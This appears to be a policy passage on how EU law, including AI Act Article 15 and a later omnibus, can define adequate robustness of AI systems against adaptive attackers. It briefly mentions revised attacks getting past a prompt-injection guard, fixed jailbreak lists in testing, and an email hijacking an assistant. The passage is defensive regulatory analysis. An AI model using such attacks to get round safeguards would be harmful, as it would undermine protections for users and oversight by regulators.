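These rules repeatedly use "appropriate", "reasonable" and "sufficient" without giving a number. Critics can argue that no standard could supply one while adaptive attackers keep breaking published defences. A standard has to describe a test that many companies can repeat, and attackers can look for what it leaves out. PIGuard blocked AutoDojo's fixed attacks but not all of the revised ones, so it would have passed a standard based on the fixed list. A bad standard could leave customers worse off than having none, because the authorities would presume that a product that passed was secure.

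The wording of the EU AI Act adds to the difficulty. Article 15 requires "appropriate" robustness in one paragraph, but another paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, which may be a much stricter standard. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) found shortcomings in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They want to align the legal terms with those of machine learning research so that the people who write standards and benchmarks know what to measure.

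EU law fairly clearly does not require a system that nobody can break. Article 15 of the AI Act tells suppliers to detect, respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent them, which would be pointless if prevention always worked. The duty continues after the sale, so a product that was adequate at launch can become inadequate when a new attack appears. Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods, so the legislators did not assume that good tests already existed.

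The omnibus shows one possible way to define adequacy without a number. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and lack adequate safeguards. According to the omnibus's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce such output, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get around them. A supplier that tested only with a fixed list of old jailbreaks would have trouble showing that its safeguards meet that description.

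Much of what the laws require does not depend on solving adversarial robustness. For example, an inspector can check whether a company reported an attack within 24 hours, provides updates for five years or keeps an inventory of its components. A standard can also require a good testing process, with a stated threat model, an adaptive attacker, a minimum number of attempts and regular retests.

It can also set exact limits for controls outside the model. If opening the front door requires typing a random four-digit code on the lock, and the lock allows three attempts, someone guessing has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in. That chance stays the same no matter how easily an email can hijack the assistant, as long as the assistant never learns the code and can't change or bypass the lock's settings.

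The reply is weaker where the product is the model's judgement. A keypad can't check whether a car has recognised a stop sign or whether an assistant has recommended an honest doctor. Regulators can require better tests and faster repairs for these systems, but they have no tested number that defines "appropriate". Companies may not learn what the word means until an authority or a court rules on a successful attack.
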